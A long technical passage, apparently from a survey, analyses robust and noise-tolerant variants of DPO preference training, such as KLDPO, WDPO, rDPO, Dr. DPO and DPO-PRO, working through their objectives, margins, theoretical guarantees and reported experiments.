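The adversary can, however, make rare examples count for far more than they should. A radius of 0.32, the one implied in the four-pair example, lets it raise a category of prompts from 1% of the data to about 17%. It chooses the category by its losses, whether or not users are likely to send more such prompts. The extra weight is useful if the category is legal questions and the model will serve a law firm, but it is wasted if the category is garbled text scraped from the web that nobody will send as a prompt.

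KL sets also contain some changes of preference. Reweighting cannot reverse any individual label, but many datasets contain similar comparisons with opposite verdicts, and reweighting can change the balance between them. Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 70% of comparisons where length was the main difference. A KL radius of 0.09 within this group is enough to make the split even, and a larger radius can produce a majority for shorter answers. If every annotator preferred the longer answer, no radius would produce any votes for the shorter one. KLDPO can therefore prepare a model for users who resemble a minority of the annotators, but not for users whose views no annotator expressed.

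An exact Wasserstein set has no such limit, because the adversary can change the examples themselves. The distance must then include an amount κ for each reversed label. With a Wasserstein distance of order 1, the adversary can reverse a share ρ/κ of the labels. Each reversal raises the loss on that pair by exactly its margin h, so the adversary raises the loss most by reversing the pairs with the largest margins. If it can reverse 5% of the labels, and the 5% of pairs with the largest margins have an average margin of 4, the average loss rises by 0.2.

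Robust training would respond by limiting the largest margins, whereas KLDPO concentrates on the smallest. Reversals would still be possible if label changes were forbidden, because swapping the two responses while keeping the label has the same effect, and it moves the data only a short distance if the responses are similar. But WDPO's penalty covers only the slope of the loss around each observed text, so it doesn't account for either kind of reversal.

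The ability to reach new examples helps when the data and the users' prompts barely overlap, since the KL divergence may then be undefined. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, but also warns that methods based on optimal transport can fail if the cost of moving probability is badly specified. In WDPO this cost is the distance between embeddings, compared token by token. Inserting a harmless word at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one place, so it may count as a long move. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" changes one token, often to another with a similar embedding, so it may count as a short one.

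Kim and colleagues' objection is therefore partly right about both methods. KLDPO can give a lot of weight to rare comparisons, and WDPO protects against inputs that cannot occur. Experiments would have to show how much performance this wastes. An embedding that lies between two words is still close to both, so stability around it may help with real paraphrases.

### The statistical guarantees

Xu and colleagues bound the error between the trained parameters and the robust optimum, the parameters that robust training would select with unlimited data. With n comparisons, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) for both WDPO and KLDPO, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons give a bound of 0.1 for the robust methods and 0.01 for DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO.

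These are upper bounds, so they don't establish that robust training needs more data. Much of the gap comes from how the proofs work. For the robust methods, Xu and colleagues show that the loss on the sample is within about n^(−1/2) of the true loss. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, so an uncertainty of n^(−1/2) in the loss allows an error of n^(−1/4) in the parameters. For ordinary DPO, they use the slope of the loss, which rises in proportion to the distance, so the same uncertainty in the slope allows an error of only n^(−1/2). This argument fails for the robust loss because the worst distribution changes with the parameters, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

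Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, report that robust training can match the rate of ordinary training. They bound the squared error of their own method, DRO-REBEL, at order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters in a simplified policy. The error itself is therefore of order n^(−1/2). They report that the same technique gives this faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO. If the proofs hold, the slower rate in the original theorems came from the method of proof rather than from robustness itself, at least under the favourable conditions that the faster rate requires.

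DRO-REBEL is a robust version of REBEL, an algorithm that uses numerical rewards instead of verdicts. REBEL samples two responses from the current model and looks up their rewards. It then trains the model so that the change in the log-odds between the two responses, divided by a step size η, matches the difference between their rewards. The loss is the squared difference between these two quantities.

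The squared loss removes a constant that weakens the DPO bounds. The logistic loss flattens at large margins, where changing the parameters barely affects it, so the data there constrain the parameters only weakly. The squared loss avoids this because its curvature is the same everywhere. DRO-REBEL can use Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ambiguity sets. Its Wasserstein version uses a gradient penalty, as WDPO does, and its KL version reweights the data, as KLDPO does.

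Both sets of theorems assume a log-linear policy, in which a fixed list of features describes each response and training adjusts only the features' weights. They also assume that the data cover all directions in which the features can vary. Xu and colleagues need this coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This condition is hard to meet when the set is large, because an adversary may be able to put most of the probability on one comparison, which leaves almost no information about the other directions.

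The bound for KLDPO also contains the factor exp(L/λ), where L is the highest possible loss and λ is a lower limit on the quantity that acts as the temperature. With L at 0.69, the loss of an untrained model, and λ at 0.005, this factor is about 10⁶⁰. The bound on the error contains the fourth root of this factor, which is still about 10¹⁵, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at the temperature used for the larger models.

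Even a fast rate would not remove conservatism. The theorems concern how far the trained parameters are from the robust optimum, but conservatism depends on how far the robust optimum is from the ordinary one. If the radius is fixed, more data reduces only the first distance.

### The emotion experiment

The clearest test of the trade-off uses GPT-2. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the model to score text for five emotions and fine-tuned another to continue texts from their first four tokens. The reward for a continuation mixed the first copy's scores for anger and fear, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. After preference training, they evaluated each model with anger weights from 0 to 1.

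DPO did best near the training mixture and fell behind as the weight moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly level across the range. The same pattern appeared when the reward was a weighted geometric mean of the two scores instead of an ordinary weighted average. The plotted averages for the ordinary weighted reward lie between roughly 0.45 and 0.75. Xu and colleagues plot the results but do not give numbers for how much the robust models lost at the training mixture.

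The many evaluation points contain less evidence than they seem to. With an ordinary weighted average, a model's mean reward at any mixture follows from its mean anger and fear scores, so each curve is a straight line apart from sampling noise. The curves show only that the robust models wrote somewhat less fearful and more angry text than the DPO model, which is the trade-off we would expect from caution.

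The experiment does not show that the ambiguity set flattened the curve, because all the models used a β of 0.1 and there was no comparison with DPO at a larger β. A larger β would also keep the model closer to its starting point, and if the starting model wrote a more even mix of fear and anger, that might have flattened the curve just as well.

### Objectives from a reward model

The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores text on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, wrote two responses to each prompt from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The labels came from the equally weighted sum of two objectives, and Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three different pairs. They then scored the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. Depending on the pair,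 three to five of these measures were not directly used to produce the labels.

WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs. For one pair, the measures included both training objectives, helpfulness and correctness, and the robust models did better on those too, so conservatism as defined here was negative. A method that gives up performance on its training objectives for protection elsewhere should do worse on them than DPO. The better explanation is that four rounds of training overfitted the DPO model and that robust training limited the overfitting.

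The shifts were also fairly mild, because one reward model produced all the scores, and a response that it scores highly for correctness will often score highly for helpfulness and coherence too. Xu and colleagues also trained on equal mixtures of two objectives and varied the mixture at evaluation. They report clear gains over DPO for both methods in two of the three cases, and highlight only WDPO in the third.

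Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM experiments and added a test on a separate dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They report that DRO-REBEL outperformed both earlier robust methods and ordinary ones. But DRO-REBEL changes the loss as well as the ambiguity set, and it uses the size of reward differences, while DPO uses only which response won. Its advantage over WDPO and KLDPO is therefore weak evidence about which ambiguity set is best.

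### The leaderboard experiment

In their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and paired the responses with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. They trained Llama models of three sizes on these pairs and tested them on the public benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH contains competition problems, and MUSR requires several steps of reasoning about a story. BBH mixes reasoning tasks, and GPQA and MMLU test knowledge. The scores below are fractions of the maximum.

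| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR | BBH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (2 epochs) | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 1B, WDPO (ρ = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3B, WDPO (ρ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
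| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The 8B model has no WDPO result because the method needs a second gradient computation at each step, which was too computationally demanding at that size.

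For the 8B model at a temperature of 0.01, KLDPO made large gains on only two of the six benchmarks. IFEval rose from 0.62 to 0.75 and MATH from 0.03 to 0.22. Scores on the other four fell slightly overall, because MUSR dropped from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that drop came from questions about where characters in a story believe an object is, on which the score fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may well be noise.

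These benchmarks do not measure a shift in preferences. Whether an answer to a MATH problem is correct does not depend on who is asking, so a better score is not evidence that a model suits a different population of users. The experiment also does not test the danger of wrong labels. A pair made from the best and worst of ten responses has a wide gap in quality according to ArmoRM, and its label always matches ArmoRM's ranking. Concentrating on high losses is least likely to do harm on this kind of data.

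The table also omits the models' scores before preference training, which makes the gains hard to interpret. HelpSteer2 is a collection of general requests, so KLDPO is unlikely to have taught the 8B model to solve seven times as many competition problems. It seems more likely that DPO damaged an ability the model already had, and that KLDPO damaged it less. Some scores also fell with longer DPO training, which supports this explanation. The 8B model's IFEval score fell from 0.62 after two epochs (passes through the data) to 0.53 after four, and the 1B model's MATH score fell from 0.08 after two epochs to 0.06 after six.

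If so, KLDPO helped by learning less from the preference data, and DPO with a larger β or even earlier stopping might have achieved much of the same benefit. Learning less may also explain KLDPO's lower MUSR score, if DPO improved the model's reasoning about stories and KLDPO did not. Alternatively, KLDPO may have damaged that reasoning by training on a few extreme pairs at a time. Only the missing scores from before training could distinguish the two explanations.

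## Methods that discount doubtful labels

KLDPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model fits worst, which does harm if those pairs are mislabeled. Other methods assume that the training data already contain errors. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) assume an error rate ε and adjust the loss on every pair to allow for it. Dr. DPO assumes no error rate and gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under the current model. None of the three trains against a worst case, although the Dr. DPO paper describes it that way.

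In the formulas below, h is the margin in favour of the labelled response, so the ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(h).

### Smoothing every label

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in 2023. Its loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h)

cDPO uses the soft-label loss with q = 1 − ε on every pair, so an ε of 0.2 gives a target margin of 1.39. It applies the same target margin whether a label is right or wrong, so a wrong label trains the model to prefer the wrong response by that same margin.

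Smoothing also counts the noise twice when many similar pairs share one margin. Suppose annotators truly prefer the better response 90% of the time, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The better response wins in 74% of the recorded labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so DPO settles at a margin of 1.05 instead of the ideal 2.20. cDPO with the correct ε of 0.2 applies the same noise again and settles at 0.59. With clean labels, cDPO at the same setting would have settled at 1.05, and its conservatism would have been 0.08 in units of loss.

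### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the expected effect of the errors instead of adding to it. The rDPO loss is

[−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is correct, this loss equals the clean DPO loss on average. For example, if the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the better response, the clean loss is 0.13. With ε at 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these average 0.13.

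rDPO's correction makes training less cautious. DPO pushes the margin towards the label with a force of σ(−h). cDPO reduces this force by ε, while rDPO increases it by ε/(1 − 2ε), even on mislabelled pairs. When ε is 0.4, rDPO adds 2, so the force is between 2 and 3 at every margin. Correct and incorrect labels then have almost equal force, and training favours the correct ones because there are more of them.

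This means the method needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for simplified policies and use it to estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO does with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at an ε of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2 and 25 at 0.4.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. This setting suits rDPO unusually well because a sentiment classifier supplied both the original labels and the final scores, every label was equally likely to be flipped, and they knew the flip rate, having set it themselves.

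### When the assumed rate is wrong

In the earlier example, where 74% of the recorded labels favour the better response, rDPO converges to the margin h at which σ(h) = (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. If ε equals the true flip rate of 0.2, h is the ideal margin of 2.20.

| Assumed ε | Margin under cDPO | Margin under rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
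| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | no finite margin |

Underestimating the error rate ε leaves rDPO somewhat cautious, though less so than DPO. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because rDPO then treats sincere disagreement as error. Once ε reaches 0.26, which is the share of labels that go against the better response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin keeps growing until training ends. cDPO degrades gradually, but every increase in ε moves it further from the ideal.

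Nobody can determine the right value of ε directly from the data. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant method, cites studies that put preference noise between 20% and 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. On Anthropic HH, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy with 0.1. But accuracy measures only which response the model favours, not by how much. Every finite margin in the table favours the better response, so accuracy alone could not distinguish between them.

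A single error rate may also be wrong for every annotator. *RE-PO*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, starts from the objection that some labels are more reliable than others, because annotators differ in expertise and effort and sometimes work from inconsistent instructions. Suppose half the labels in the example come from careful annotators who err 5% of the time and half from careless ones who err 35% of the time. The average is still 20%. If the two groups labelled different topics, rDPO with an ε of 0.2 would have no finite margin on the careful group's topics and would stop at 0.85 on the careless group's. The margin would be too large on the careful group's topics and too small on the careless group's, even though ε matches the average error rate.

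### How Dr. DPO reweights

Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating a noise rate at all. Their method looks for a distribution P, within a set KL divergence of the training data, that solves

max over P of E_P[log σ(h)]

The quantity log σ(h) is the log-likelihood of a label, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The distribution with the highest average log-likelihood is therefore the one with the lowest average loss. Its weights are proportional to

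exp(−loss/β′)

Here β′ is a temperature, separate from DPO's β. As in KLDPO, it is a fixed setting, usually 1. Substituting the weights back gives the loss that Dr. DPO minimises:

−β′ log E[exp(−loss/β′)]

The change takes one line of code. As β′ grows, the weights approach equality and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The four pairs used earlier for KLDPO show the direction of the reweighting. A pair's push is its weight multiplied by σ(−h), the force with which DPO moves the pair's margin.

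| Loss | Dr. DPO weight (β′ = 1) | Share of push, DPO | Share of push, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 29% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 0.06 | 50% | 18% |

Dr. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model fits best, but these contribute little to training because their loss is already nearly flat. A pair's effect on training is greatest where σ(h) = 1/(1 + β′), which at the default setting is a margin of zero. Dr. DPO therefore learns most from pairs whose two responses the model rates about equally, and little from pairs where it rates the rejected response much higher.

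### Is this a worst case?

Wu and colleagues say that Dr. DPO optimises against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". They illustrate this with a correctly labelled pair that has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a mislabelled pair that has a log-likelihood of −1.0. With β′ at 0.1, the correct pair gets a weight of about 2 and the mislabelled pair about 0, so the weighted sum is −0.2, compared with −1.1 under equal weights. They conclude that these weights are more reasonable and are also a worst-case distribution.

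The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second isn't. Training aims to raise the log-likelihood, so an adversary would put all the weight on the second pair and bring the sum down to −2.0. The value of −0.2 is the best that any reweighting could achieve. On the four pairs in the table, the average loss is 0.78 and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.56. The Dr. DPO loss therefore isn't a worst-case loss, which can't be lower than the average because the adversary could leave the weights unchanged.

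The theoretical guarantee for Dr. DPO has the same problem. It is meant to show that the loss on an ideal distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term for sampling error. But the proof uses the average log-likelihood as the loss, and log-likelihood should be high. An upper limit on it restricts how well the model can fit the ideal distribution and does not rule out a poor fit.

Wu and colleagues can be read more charitably, because they also describe the target as an "ideal" distribution that orders the pairs correctly, and they say that the quantity to maximise varies between applications of DRO. On this reading, the data are a corrupted copy of the ideal distribution, and the method searches nearby for the clean version. That aim is coherent and belongs with Huber's outlier-resistant statistics, but it is not worst-case training and does not protect against a future shift.

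Later papers describe Dr. DPO's mechanism more accurately without disputing its name. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the highest log-likelihood over the ambiguity set and observe that the weights favour pairs the current policy already satisfies. By contrast, a survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the adversary in robust DPO as concentrating on pairs with high loss. Kim and colleagues nevertheless list Dr. DPO among the methods that maximise loss over an ambiguity set. Their complaint that such methods are too conservative doesn't apply to Dr. DPO.

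### The price of trusting the majority

At the default β′ of 1, exp(−loss) equals σ(h), so Dr. DPO maximises the average probability that the model assigns to the labels. This explains much of its tolerance for noise. A wrong label replaces σ(h) with 1 − σ(h), so if the average on clean labels is A, uniform flips at rate ε change it to ε + (1 − 2ε)A. When ε is below one half, the same policy maximises both averages. With unlimited data, random flips at such a rate would not change the result, and the developer would not need to know ε.

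The same property makes the method override real disagreement. Suppose many similar pairs share one margin and a fraction p of the labels favours the first response. For β′ above 1, Dr. DPO settles at

h = β′/(β′ − 1) × log(p/(1 − p))

KLDPO shrinks the ordinary margin, but Dr. DPO enlarges it. If 70% of annotators prefer longer answers, DPO settles at a margin of 0.85, which reproduces the 70%. Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 settles at 1.69, which implies that 84% prefer longer answers. When β′ is 1 or less, no finite margin minimizes the loss. Wu and colleagues call a β′ of 0.5 "conservative" because it reduces the influence of doubtful pairs. But if "conservative" means learning too little from sound data, this setting does the opposite with the majority view, and it almost erases the minority view.

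Dr. DPO also discounts hard pairs that are labeled correctly. It discounts the fourth pair in the table equally heavily whether its label is right or wrong, so a model that starts out strongly favoring the wrong response will learn the right one slowly.

The weights also depend on the model's current losses, so a systematic error can gain weight during training. If annotators regularly mistake confident answers for correct ones, the model soon learns the pattern, the mislabelled pairs get low losses, and the method starts to discount the few careful labels as errors. When more than half of the labels on some kind of pair are wrong, Dr. DPO moves further in the wrong direction than DPO does. With 60% wrong, DPO settles at a margin of −0.41 for the better response, and Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 settles at −0.81.

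### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues' main results, from 2024, are for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues, flipped between 0% and 40% of the training labels at random, and then ran one epoch of preference training with β at 0.1. Preference accuracy is the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model favours the response annotators chose. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the chosen one.

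| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 62.27 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.72 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 65.38 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Smoothing the labels made almost no difference to accuracy. cDPO scored 63.48% with no labels flipped and 55.31% with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues do not state which ε they used for cDPO and rDPO, so the comparison with those two methods is hard to judge.

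Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level, but most of its lead over DPO is present before any labels are flipped. The lead is 2.6 points with no flips and 3.6 with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already present in HH, and Chowdhury and colleagues' best ε of 0.1 on the same dataset supports this explanation. The initial lead may come partly from these errors and partly from the training objective. The average of σ(h) is a smoothed version of accuracy, so Dr. DPO trains on something close to the measure used to score it, while DPO's log loss also rewards sensible margins.

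Accuracy still fell by 7.4 points as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, although random flips would leave Dr. DPO's ideal policy unchanged. The likely reason is a lack of data. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² estimate, 170,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 7,000 clean ones, and changing the loss can't recover the missing information.

The win rates are harder to believe. Dr. DPO scored five points higher after training with 40% of the labels flipped than after training on the original labels, and rDPO also improved slightly. Random errors should not make a model better, so something else must be moving these scores by several points. Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO with 40% of labels flipped is therefore probably an unreliable measure of its benefit.

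Dr. DPO also had the highest win rate with Llama-2-13B, at 63.67%, compared with 60.54% for rDPO, 59.05% for DPO and 53.52% for cDPO. When Wu and colleagues corrupted the text of the responses instead of the labels, by masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens, Dr. DPO's lead in accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Discounting within each prompt

Kim and colleagues later used Dr. DPO as a baseline for DPO-PRO, and those experiments are covered with DPO-PRO's results. Wang and colleagues modified Dr. DPO for a setting with no human labels. Their model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains on pairs in which an answer that matches it is preferred to one that doesn't.

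Standard Dr. DPO compares pairs across the whole dataset, so a difficult question can lose most of its weight to easy ones. Wang and colleagues fix the total weight of each question and reweight only among its own pairs. They also lower the temperature when the vote is split, which discounts doubtful labels more strongly where the majority is most likely to be due to chance in sampling. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing test-time method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it also includes a separate mechanism against forgetting, so this result does not isolate the effect of reweighting.

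Their analysis also quantifies the majority problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time. By their bound, the majority answer from 33 attempts is wrong at most 7% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority answer is wrong at least 93% of the time, and further attempts make it look more certain. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting such an error generally requires outside supervision, and they designed their method only for mistakes caused by too few attempts.

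## Restricting the uncertainty to the preference labels

DPO-PRO again trains against a worst case, but its adversary can change only the preference labels. The prompts, the responses and the weight of each pair stay as they were in the developer's data. Kim and colleagues expect this restriction to avoid the unnecessary caution of joint methods such as WDPO and KLDPO. Small examples worked out from the formulas only partly support that expectation.

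### Why only the labels

The main argument for restricting the uncertainty to the labels is that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, while label noise persists however much data they collect. Kim and colleagues add that iterative versions of DPO keep replacing the prompts and responses as the model changes, which makes noise in them matter even less. This doesn't apply to their own experiments, which train for one epoch on fixed datasets. Model judges and reward models are also increasingly replacing human annotators, and they bring their own errors to the labels.

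Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) strengthen this argument in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, which studies how to use past data to choose actions for individuals, such as which assistance program to offer an unemployed person. A decision-maker can usually see who the people in a new setting are and correct directly for a change in that population. They can't see a change in how the same people respond until new outcomes arrive, so guarding against the worst case is more useful there. *Factored DRO*, a 2022 method for similar problems, also handles the two kinds of shift separately. The same reasoning applies to language models, because a deployed model's logs record what users ask but not which of two answers they would have preferred.

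### One adversary for each pair

For a pair with soft label q, let ℓ₁ = −log σ(h) be the loss if y₁ is the preferred response and ℓ₂ = −log σ(−h) the loss if y₂ is. DPO-PRO minimises

average over pairs of max over p of [p ℓ₁ + (1 − p) ℓ₂]

where p is a probability that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

This is a chi-squared set for a label with two possible values. A single vote has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so the adversary can move the label by up to √ρ standard deviations. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, it can move a label of 0.5 to between 0.34 and 0.66, and a label of 0.8 to between 0.67 and 0.93.

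The expression in brackets is a straight line in p, so the adversary always goes to one end of the range:

- if h > 0, p̂ = max(0, q − √(ρq(1 − q)))
- if h < 0, p̂ = min(1, q + √(ρq(1 − q)))

The adversary therefore always moves the label against the response that the model favours. If q is 0.8 and the model favours y₁, the label falls to 0.67 and training raises the margin less than DPO would. If the model favours y₂, the label rises to 0.93 and training corrects the model faster. At a margin of −1, the push towards y₁ is 0.66, compared with 0.53 under DPO. The extra push does harm if the label is wrong and the model was right, but it is limited because p̂ cannot exceed 1. KLDPO has no such limit and can give a single pair most of the weight in a batch.

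The limits of 0 and 1 matter only when the model disagrees with a strong label. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary reaches 1 if q is above 0.91 and the model favours y₂, and reaches 0 if q is below 0.09 and the model favours y₁.

### Why the gradient is exact

The worst label p̂ depends on the model, which would normally complicate the gradient. Kim and colleagues treat p̂ as a constant and differentiate only the two losses. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, which says that the slope of a maximum equals the slope at the adversary's best choice, provided there is only one best choice. In this case there is also a more direct reason. The model affects p̂ only through the sign of h, so p̂ stays constant until h crosses zero. The slope with respect to h is

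σ(h) − p̂

which is the soft-label slope with p̂ in place of q. A training step computes the margin, checks its sign, replaces the label and then proceeds as in DPO.

Each pair's worst case depends on that pair alone, so the average gradient over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. KLDPO's estimate is biased because a pair's weight depends on which other pairs are in its batch.

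Kim and colleagues argue in their proof that the best choice of p is unique because the objective is linear, but this fails at h = 0, where the two losses are equal and every p gives the same result. The robust loss has a kink at this point, and every pair starts training there. Their formula resolves the tie by raising q. At a radius of 0.1, it turns a label of 0.4 into 0.55, so the first update on that pair pushes the model towards the response that most annotators rejected. The error should be negligible over a full training run, because once a pair's margin has moved, the next update on that pair uses the correct side of the formula.

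### A penalty on the size of the margin

The two possible losses differ by exactly the margin:

ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ = log(σ(h)/σ(−h)) = h

Moving the label by an amount c against the model therefore adds c|h| to the loss. Away from the limits of 0 and 1, this gives

DPO-PRO loss = soft-label DPO loss + √(ρq(1 − q)) × |h|

When the adversary reaches a limit, c is the distance from q to that limit. Kim and colleagues prove the same result in terms of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and interpret it as a penalty on overconfidence. The coefficient c depends on how uncertain the label is, and |h| measures how strongly the model favours one response. At a radius of 0.1, c is 0.16 for a label of 0.5, 0.13 for 0.8 and 0.07 for 0.95.

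A penalty proportional to |h| pushes the margin toward zero equally strongly however small the margin is. Statisticians use such penalties to set weak effects to exactly zero, and DPO-PRO likewise sets the margins for weak preferences to exactly zero.

### Labels that call for no change

Kim and colleagues describe the penalty but do not work out the margin it leads to. The calculation is short if each pair's margin can move freely. For q above one half, the slope is zero where σ(h) = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), so the best margin is

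h = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), with p̂ = q − √(ρq(1 − q))

as long as p̂ is above one half. If p̂ is one half or less, any positive margin is too large and the best margin is zero. Labels below one half behave symmetrically. Solving for the boundary shows that the best margin is zero whenever

|q − ½| ≤ ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ))

The table gives the best margins for the four radii that Kim and colleagues used in their experiments.

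| Soft label q | DPO | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.14 | 2.67 |
| Labels with a best margin of 0 | 0.5 only | 0.46–0.54 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.26–0.74 |

At a radius of 0.3, the model learns nothing from a pair on which 70% of annotators agree. How much this matters depends on how many labels fall in the range where this happens, which varies between datasets.

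In a real model, pairs share parameters, so a pair with a weak label lowers the margins of the others. Suppose a group of similar pairs shares one margin, and half the pairs have a label of 0.6 and half have 0.9. DPO settles at a margin of 1.10. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 settles at 0.51, but it would settle at 1.42 if the developer deleted the pairs labelled 0.6.

### Strong labels lose margin too

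Kim and colleagues say that the penalty diminishes when the preference signal is strong, which allows the model to express stronger preferences. The coefficient does diminish, but the reduction in the margin grows. At a radius of 0.1, the margin falls by 0.66 for a label of 0.8, by 0.94 for 0.95 and by 1.45 for 0.99.

The margin falls further because the DPO loss is flatter at large margins, so even a small change to the loss moves the optimum a long way. For a small radius, the reduction is about √(ρ/(q(1 − q))), which grows as q approaches 1. With β at 0.25, the value Kim and colleagues used in training, a label of 0.95 leads DPO to multiply the odds of y₁ against y₂ by about 130,000, and DPO-PRO by about 3,000.

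Measured in loss, conservatism falls slowly as the label gets stronger. If the label is exactly right, conservatism at a radius of 0.1 is 0.040 for a label of 0.8, 0.028 for 0.95 and 0.018 for 0.99. Whether it matters for strong labels therefore depends on what the developer cares about. The two responses keep their order and the loss rises only a little, but the model ends up much closer to the reference policy than the label warrants.

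### Which label errors it guards against

Smaller margins help when labels overstate a preference. An overconfident reward model produces such labels, and so do annotators who share a taste that users don't have. For a label of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO has a lower loss than DPO if the true probability is below 0.74. For a label of 0.95, the threshold is 0.92.

If users' preferences are the reverse of the annotators', DPO-PRO only limits the damage, because it can shrink a margin to zero but never reverse it. With a label of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.3, DPO-PRO's loss is 0.90, which is lower than DPO's 1.19 but higher than the untrained model's 0.69.

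Random errors, by contrast, pull labels towards one half and so understate preferences. In the earlier example, where random flips reduced a true 90% preference to 74%, DPO settles at a margin of 1.05 instead of the ideal 2.20. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 settles at 0.41, even further from the ideal than cDPO at 0.59. A developer who expects random errors should want larger margins, which rDPO provides.

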